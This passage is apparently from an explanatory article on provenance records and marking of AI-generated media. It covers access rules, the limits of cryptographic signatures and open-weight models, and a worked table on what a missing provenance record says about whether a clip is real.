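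Access rules affect how well this filtering works. A developer can check signed records on its own computers, even for a billion files. Google's website bans bulk checking, and other AI companies are not on the Code's list of groups with unlimited free access. Rules that slow down attackers would therefore also prevent useful bulk screening, unless companies made separate agreements.

None of these methods can prove that a human made something. A C2PA camera can photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the resulting record of a photo taken by a camera will be accurate. A student can sign a PDF of a chatbot's essay, and the signature will identify the student without showing the university who wrote the essay.

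Provenance also can't cover open-weight models that people run without marking. For open-source systems, the Code requires signatories only to advise users in the documentation against tampering with metadata marks. It also acknowledges that a signing key may not be secure when the model runs on a user's own computer. From January 2027, California will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required disclosures. That may make unmarked models harder to find, but it won't affect copies that people already have.

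### Proving what is authentic

Because of these gaps, some people favour marking authentic media over trying to detect everything made by AI. Young and colleagues expect synthetic media to outnumber authentic media eventually, and consider "certifying reality itself" a priority.

The best argument for signed provenance records is that they need only the publisher's cooperation, and a better AI model doesn't help forgers break the cryptography. A newspaper that signs its videos wants the signature to survive, whereas detecting AI content by its marks requires every important generator to add them and its users to leave them in place. Forgers who want people to believe a fake video gain nothing by removing the signature from a real one. They have to steal a key or fool a trusted device. The newspaper can also give everyone the checker, which doesn't need retraining when a new model appears.

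The weakness of signed provenance records is that authentic media can lack them. Suppose a newsroom thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake before checking for a record, and that forgers never obtain a valid one. The chance that a clip without a record is real then depends on the share of real clips that still have one when they reach the newsroom.

| Share of real clips with a surviving record | Chance that a clip without a record is real |
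|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

At present the newsroom can infer almost nothing from a missing record. If nearly every real clip had one, a missing record would become strong evidence of a fake. But the few real clips without records would not be a random selection. They would include footage from people with old phones, and from witnesses to abuses who had no access to signing tools or feared that a record would identify them. A government accused of an atrocity could then point to the missing record as a reason to dismiss genuine evidence.

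Young and colleagues recognise this danger. They suggest that checkers may eventually need to state explicitly when they cannot establish a file's provenance, and that investigators should then use other evidence. For the witness's video, the newsroom would have to use its current methods, such as comparing the buildings with satellite images and finding other people who were there.
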